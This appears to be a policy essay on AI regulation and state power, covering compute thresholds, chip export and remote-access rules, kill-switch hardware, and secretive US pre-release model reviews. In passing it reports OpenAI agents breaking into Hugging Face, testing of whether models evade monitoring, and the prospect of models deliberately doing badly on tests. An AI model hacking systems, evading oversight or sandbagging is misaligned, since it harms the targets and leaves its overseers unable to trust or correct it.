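Regulators of aircraft and medicines have great power over companies but do not make what they approve. Mark and Scher explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from laboratory work through human trials, decides whether it can be sold, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. The manufacturer pays for the tests and submits the results.

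The FDA receives much confidential information, including how to make the drug, but it has no drug factories, and federal law forbids its staff to exploit trade secrets. The FAA is a less pure example because it also runs air traffic control, but it doesn't gain control of an airliner by certifying it.

| | What does the state own or operate? | What does the regulator get? | What makes evasion hard? |
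|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | Almost everything | Physical possession of the material | Scarce material and large plants |
| Nuclear energy since 1975 | Weapons and a few power stations | Safety records and rights of inspection | The same |
| Encryption before 2000 | Its own separate systems | Technical details and, with Clipper, the keys | Very little |
| Aircraft | Air traffic control and military aircraft | Designs and test results | Aircraft need airports, crews and insurance |
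| Medicines | Few or no factories | Trial results and manufacturing details | Doctors and pharmacies want approved drugs |

Licensing concentrates capability in the state when the regulator gains something it can use from the approval process, or when the state itself does what it forbids others to do. The effect is strongest when everyone depends on a scarce input that the state can withhold. The Atomic Energy Commission met all three conditions in 1946. The FDA meets almost none of them, and a company that loses its approval can sue the agency.

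This restraint can weaken oversight. The FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' own employees to check designs, and it approved Boeing's 737 MAX without properly understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. More engineers of its own would have made the FAA a better regulator and might have helped it catch the problem, without requiring it to operate an airline.

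Promoting an industry while regulating it is a different fault, and a regulator can have this fault even if it operates nothing itself. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a crash in Florida prompted criticism much like what the Atomic Energy Commission had faced.

### Which of these AI resembles

The case for a nuclear comparison rests mainly on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Training a frontier model also takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide. A government could therefore watch a handful of companies, and the United States already restricts exports of the chips. The paper acknowledges that the comparison would weaken if developers learned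 to train strong models with less compute or across many sites.

Even if chips stay scarce, anyone who obtains a finished model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can copy them without limit. Fissile material can't be copied, so each bomb needs its own. Running copies of a model still takes chips, though far fewer than training did. Once a developer has published the weights, a government that wants to control the model is in much the same position as the US government was when it tried to control PGP.

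The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments can't keep AI from spreading, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. They also argue that trying to stop the spread would leave the market with fewer suppliers and a few vulnerable points of failure. This is persuasive for a model that is a year or two old, but less so for the newest one, because even a temporary lead can matter in attacking computer networks.

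Mark and Scher, who focus more on knowledge than on chips, offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, though they expect a hard fight over free speech. The 1946 Act required every contractor and licensee to give restricted data only to people whom the FBI had investigated and the Commission had cleared. A similar rule for AI would have the further drawback of letting the government decide who may work in the field, even at a private company that took no public money.

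The nuclear comparison fits AI worst on ownership. In 1946 Congress protected a monopoly that the government already had, but companies built today's frontier models and own most of the chips. A government that wanted the control over AI that the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear energy would have to buy or seize those models and chips, against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies.

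A licensing agency for AI would look more like the FDA, except that officials with a copy of a model could use it immediately, whereas FDA officials can't treat patients with the results of a drug trial. The agency would be most like the FDA if it tested models on the developer's computers and kept only the results.

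## Controls on AI chips and computing power

A government that wanted to control AI as it once controlled uranium would have to start with chips and data centres, because officials can count and inspect both, and can stop chips at a border.

### Why governments reach for compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for regulating AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, pointed out that few companies make the chips, huge data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count both chips and the operations they perform.

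*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that inspectors can find a large data centre from its electricity use or heat, but can't tell from these alone whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. No published study has measured how often such methods raise false alarms.

Governments have used or considered six instruments, which give the state very different powers:

| Instrument | What the state learns | What it can refuse | What it can switch off |
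|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The developer's own figure for a training run | Nothing, unless the law also requires a licence | Nothing |
| Chip export licence | The buyer, the quantity and the intended use | A shipment | Nothing already delivered |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents chips, who owns the customer and how much it uses | A customer's access | A customer's account, through the cloud company |
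| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | A resale, if the law requires approval | Nothing |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | More chips for a buyer whose chips have moved | Nothing |
| Remote disabling | Whether a chip has a valid licence, and perhaps how much it has computed | A new licence | The chip itself |

### How a compute threshold works

Suppose N chips each have a top speed of R operations a second, run at a fraction u of that speed, and train a model for t seconds. The total computation is

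C = N × R × u × t

A typical AI chip of the past few years can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and under ten days to reach 10²⁵. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, the larger run costs about $140 million and the smaller one $14 million.

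The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold.

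All these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay under a threshold by splitting training between sites or by distillation (training a new model on an older one's answers).

### From counting compute to testing models

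In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier, so a law whose only test was a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some of the world's most capable models.

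The main cause is better algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same computation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point the same day, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), and said the company had been proposing a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently. Others have argued for raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because frontier developers' use of computation has grown so fast. Both arguments are sound, because bigger budgets bring harmless models above any fixed threshold and better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it.

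David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favor well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is sound if the threshold is the only test, since a start-up can raise $14 million. A law could avoid most of the problem by also setting a minimum revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties.

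Replacing compute with another measure of training doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies set shared limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. But reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan proposed using independent evaluators inside the companies to test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they already do.

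*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from military examples. Ukraine's armed forces use small models that run on cheap chips and have roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest large language models. These models would fall below any compute threshold. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to run live tests for dangerous capabilities instead.

Compute remains useful for deciding which models to test first. After Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure undermined proposed treaties under which inspectors would watch every large cluster of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the most dangerous models may still need a lot of compute. If such a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods have since cut the requirement by two-thirds, training an equivalent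 model still takes 10²⁶. Those figures are guesses, but the reasoning holds as long as the most capable models also need the most compute.

The change from counting to testing increases what the state may acquire, because a regulator that counts operations receives only a number.

### Export licences for chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licences and gets a record of who buys what. It can refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it, but it cannot stop a chip that has already reached its buyer.

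The Biden administration tried to extend licensing worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how much computing power many of them could import. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it relaxed its policy on China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had refused applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 by default, but would now judge them case by case. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely.

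The government had authorised those sales in December 2025 in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that this happened because nobody had defined the military uses the controls were meant to prevent, so the debate turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. In this form of function creep, which requires no data, the executive took a power that Congress had given it to protect national security and also used it to raise money.

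### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so it covers chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. But the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had, until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not define the term or give a timetable.

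A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to have a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

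Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

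The limit applies across data centres that work together as one. If a Japanese operator rents a Chinese customer 500 of these chips at each of two linked sites, each site is below the limit but the total of 1,000 chips is above it. The operator has to do several things that used to be none of its business:

- find out who ultimately owns each large customer
- get a licence before it starts supplying a Chinese customer above the limit, even if it bought the chips for something else
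- get a licence by mid-February 2027 if it already supplies one, or face restrictions on future exports

Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The government holds that some earlier arrangements were already illegal, a view the firm describes as contestable.

Mann measured infrastructural power within a state's own territory, but this rule gives Washington some control over whom a Japanese data centre may serve. It also benefits American companies. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent as long as the government receives the required reports.

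Outside checks on the rule are weak. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court, though constitutional claims are still allowed. Secrecy and speed are useful when a company could otherwise rush to buy chips before a ban, but the exemption also covers slow and routine decisions. Export-control law can also apply to models themselves, as an order on Anthropic's models showed.

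Congress has its own proposals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, rather than by regulating the chips as the November rule does. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales, so it would add a check from outside the executive branch as well as a restriction. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls.

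### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and they could check their customers much as banks do, by verifying who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Biden's executive order called for checks on foreign customers. It also required companies to report any cluster with fast enough networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

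Providers already collect much of the data for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on power use, network traffic and similar signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers trying to disguise their work. A customer can also divide a job among several providers, each of which sees too little to report.

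To catch a customer who splits a large job among several providers, someone would have to combine the providers' records, and a government agency is the obvious candidate. The agency would then know which companies, universities and foreign governments rent large amounts of computing power, and when their use suddenly rises. The governance researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a narrower design, in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This design would miss a split job unless providers shared their totals, but totals reveal much less than full customer files.

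A cloud provider can easily cut off a customer by closing its account. A government that can order the provider to do so can interrupt a company's work within minutes, with no changes to the hardware. This is the nearest thing to an off switch that exists today, but it works only on rented chips.

### Registries, location checks and off switches

Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique number and report its first buyer, and owners would report later sales. If inspectors visited a data centre and found only 9,000 of the 10,000 chips registered there, they would know that 1,000 had gone somewhere else. A government could also use the registry to see whose chips it could requisition in an emergency.

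A location check can catch a missing chip sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves little, because networks are often slow. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server.

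The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where the chips are and who is using them, in effect a registry of American chips abroad. The technology seems practical, since Nvidia has already developed optional software that lets customers track the location of their own chips. A government that ran the tracking servers itself would know where all the chips are, but if the manufacturer ran them, it could limit its reports to chips that appear to have moved.

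Remote disabling goes further. One design described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security blocks into each chip.
2. An authority issues a signed licence for a certain amount of computation.
3. The blocks check the signature and reduce the remaining allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

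The blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. A third adapts chips' existing debugging counters, which makes it the cheapest design but also the easiest for a chip's owner to tamper with. None is ready for use. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature.

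Nvidia opposes building off switches into its chips. In August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned the company about alleged back doors, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement denying that any existed and opposing proposals to add them, citing the Clipper chip as a lesson. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since few foreign customers want a chip that the US government can turn off, but the technical worry is legitimate. Anyone who stole the signing key, or found a flaw like the one Blaze found in Clipper, might be able to stop data centres across the world or remove their limits.

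### Computers that governments are building

Limits on private compute would shift power most if governments were building up their own at the same time. Several are, though none of the main public programmes comes close to the largest companies:

| Programme | Planned size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, plus other federal supercomputers | Federal laboratories, and outside researchers and companies that the Energy Department approves |
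| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Commercial customers, with a share of the time for publicly supported users |
| California's CalCompute | Not set | Researchers and others, on terms still to be decided |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research in areas including energy, biotechnology and national security, and to vet outside users. By December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements to take part. AMD and its partners are supplying two more supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in a $1 billion partnership under which the government and the companies share the computing power.

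The EU plans to raise about €20 billion for its gigafactories, mostly from private investors. EU funds can cover up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and the EU gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. California's SB 53 set out a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud that would preferably be based at the University of California. The law requires a consortium to report on the design by January 2027 and makes the project depend on later funding.

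Private developers own far more AI computing power than governments do. xAI had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025, and that October Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in the machines it catalogues doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The catalogue covers only a small part of the world's capacity, but the trend is clear. Governments have more computing power than before but a smaller share of the total, so judged by ownership alone, computing power is not concentrated in the state.

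The American government's position is stronger than ownership alone suggests. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others, possibly including orders for chips or cloud services. The rules for private developers also don't apply to the federal government. Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast as the chip in the earlier example, so the larger Argonne machine, with 100,000 of them, could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The Energy Department wouldn't have to file a report with California for that, because a state generally can't regulate federal agencies.

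Public compute can also spread capability more widely. If CalCompute gave university researchers enough chips to study frontier models, the researchers would depend less on the companies and could check the claims of both companies and officials. Genesis may do some of this too, but the department that decides who can use the platform also builds the country's nuclear weapons, and its priorities will sometimes differ from those of independent critics.

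### Warnings from supporters of compute controls

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and centralise power. They recommended exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting confidential data, using controls only where a danger justifies acting in advance, and reviewing the rules regularly. They also proposed that the riskiest training runs require digital signatures from several parties, so that no government or company could authorise one alone.

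Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories are independent, and the Clipper chip's two key holders were not. Dividing the keys between a government, a foreign ally and an outside body would make the arrangement harder to abuse, but it would also be slower in an emergency and would let each party block a harmless run for its own reasons.

Gupta and Reddie worry less about the state than about companies. When a rule depends on data centres and chips, the few firms that own them influence what counts as evidence and what oversight seems feasible. This criticism also applies to testing, since evaluators need the firms' cooperation, but a test measures something closer to the harm than computing power is.

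Newer proposals would give the public more information without giving officials control over computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and research on stronger models. An independent auditor would verify the figures, perhaps with methods that keep the underlying data private. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Because such figures cover all of a company's computing, they would be harder to game than a threshold for each training run, but their reliability would still depend on the auditor's access and honesty.

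*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a standard from nuclear inspections. Tampering with a chip would have to leave traces that an inspector could find, but it would not have to be impossible. Inspectors would still need a court, a regulator or a treaty partner to act on this evidence, whereas an official with an off switch could stop a data centre before explaining why.

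## Testing and licensing AI models before release

Someone has to test a finished model to find out whether it can break into a hospital's computers, because no one can tell from the size of its training run. A government must decide who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

### Four levels of state involvement

The lightest approach relies on safety rules that each company writes for itself and publishes. A government can go further by making companies hire an outside auditor, by testing their models itself, or by forbidding a release until an official has approved it.

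| Level | What the state holds | What it can stop in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published company rules | The company's own documents and incident reports | Nothing | California's SB 53 |
| Outside audit | An independent check on those documents | Nothing | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Government testing | Access to the model and knowledge of what it can do | Nothing, unless another law applies | The US Commerce Department's testing agreements |
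| Approval before release | A veto, and usually test results as well | The release | China's registration of chatbots |

Officials who test a model before release learn what it can do and may be able to use it while they have access, which increases the government's capability. Officials who approve releases have legal authority, which they could in principle exercise by relying on an auditor's report, without access to the model. The state's share of capability rises most when a government does both, because it can then use a model that it keeps from everyone else.

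### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The United States began with voluntary tests. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In late June, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to join them.

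NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs the tests. It describes its job as leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, in coordination with defence and intelligence agencies. Its agreements give the state access to models but no veto over them. The centre also has no military or intelligence operations of its own in which to use a model.

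Outsiders could check the centre's work mainly through its published findings. In June 2026 Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the matter with the White House in a letter. The centre's website does have an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, so the pause may not have applied to foreign models. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but if they are right, the centre is losing the independence that made its findings useful to people outside the government.

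### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of reviewing frontier models, and made NIST one of the bodies they had to consult. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to set up the following procedure:

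1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
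5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access to help them protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. A final clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Under the order's text, the threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at attacking computers would not be a covered frontier model.

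The order barely covers what happens after the 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that it sets no limit on how long the trusted partners have a model to themselves, and doesn't specify whether the government's access ends. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model within that circle indefinitely. This is usually unlikely, because most developers want to sell their models widely, but it is conceivable for a model exceptionally good at attack.

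Even 30 days can add up. If a developer releases a stronger model every d days, and the government always takes its full 30, then the government has something better than any customer has for this share of the time:

30 / d

If a developer releases a new model every 90 days, a 30-day review keeps the government ahead of the public a third of the time. With a release every 60 days, that rises to half. Officials originally planned a 90-day review, according to Just Security, which would have kept the government permanently ahead at one release a quarter.

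The order calls for protections during the review, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and "use". A rule on use could limit what officials do with a model, for example by letting them test it but not hack with it. However, the order leaves the content of the rule to the agencies and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that suspected misuse could sue only under a contract or some other law.

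### The NSA's two interests

The NSA judges how dangerous a model is at hacking, and it also hacks foreign networks itself to collect intelligence. Its director has traditionally also led Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. Both organisations would have reason to want any model that passes the threshold. The Congressional Research Service says the review gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

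There is a decent case for giving the NSA this job. It knows better than most civilian officials what a serious attack requires, and developers could train their models to do badly on a published test. But a lower threshold gives the NSA more models to examine, and because the threshold is classified, the public can't tell whether it is too low.

The order also spreads some capability beyond the federal government by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could draw attackers, much as the phone companies' wiretap systems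 drew Salt Typhoon.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House said the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that the framework was not classified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials presented it to invited companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document, so companies are relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

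What the public knows of the terms comes from people who attended such briefings. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which reports that the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly
- leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download
- requires high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses a model
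- gives the review to officials from several offices
- encourages companies to submit models that are close to release, rather than early versions

The access logs would be a real safeguard if someone outside the executive branch could read them, but no known term provides for that. It is also unclear who controls the storage of a model's weights. If the developer does, the government can use the model only on the developer's terms, but a government with its own copy of the weights could keep running the model after the review. The definition of a covered model is so loose that one person briefed on it told Axios it amounts to the government saying "you know what I mean".

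The framework was in use by September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of the company's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Outsiders have had little success getting the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis. The group argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and that excluded companies cannot know why they were left out. In October two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the document, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

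The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. However, it later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A month after the agreement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the AI testing framework covers and whether it lets developers share them with foreign governments.

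### Whether it amounts to licensing

Developers can legally skip the review, so the framework is not strictly a licensing system. Critics argue that skipping it has become too risky to be a free choice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now controls what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access, without explicit authority from Congress. In one hypothetical abuse it describes, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuse the Democrats the same status, and tell nobody.

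Some on the right agree with the diagnosis. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result seemed likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

Defenders of the order can point to its disclaimer. Just Security, though critical of the order, says that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. Meta had not signed a testing agreement three weeks after the order, which suggests that companies had some room to refuse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary.

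The second defence is that some review of this kind is necessary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. A month's warning gives banks and utilities time to repair the weaknesses such a model would find. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a president may have to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supports voluntary testing to protect the public without "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

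The need for testing is well established, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. Only the test and its threshold are classified, and officials could publish the rest without helping hackers. The framework gives the government much of a licensing agency's power to delay a release, without the protections applicants normally have. A company that the FDA turns down receives reasons and can go to court. A developer whose review drags on has no formal decision to challenge, and if it releases the model anyway, the government can turn to export controls, which Congress has largely shielded from lawsuits. A statute that openly required a licence could therefore leave officials with less discretion than the voluntary framework does.

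Large developers may not mind this arrangement, which Just Security argues they can use to gain legitimacy from the state and keep competitors out. According to Semafor, some in the industry worry that companies which missed the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected on the public's behalf that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work".

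### Oversight that leaves the model with the company

American states have chosen lighter oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state documents from developers but no access to their models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, and report critical incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

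New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can check whether a company follows its safety framework, which a state official can't tell just by reading the published document.

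Outside investigators have already found a lot without a government taking possession of anything. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, according to Protect Democracy, and published their analysis within about six weeks. However, OpenAI chose these investigators and decided what they could see. An audit law prevents a company from refusing an audit, but an auditor that the company picks and pays still has a reason to be lenient.

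The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It starts by asking a developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then require the developer to provide access to the model through its normal software interface or other technical means, and to provide the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

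Several limits make it harder for the Commission to turn this access into power. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete the data once it has served that purpose. The EU's courts can review the fines. The Commission also has no army or spy agency that could use a model to attack anyone, which probably protects developers more reliably than the rules on deletion do. But it doesn't approve models before release, so criminals may already have a dangerous one by the time the Commission acts.

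### China's registration of chatbots

China requires approval, at least for services aimed at the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

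Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot will say. A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The standard's list of risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

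The regulator can also make a company explain its training data and algorithms. Officials gain useful knowledge from this, but they gain more from controlling what hundreds of chatbots tell their users. The rules exempt AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public, so a police force can run an unregistered model for its own work.

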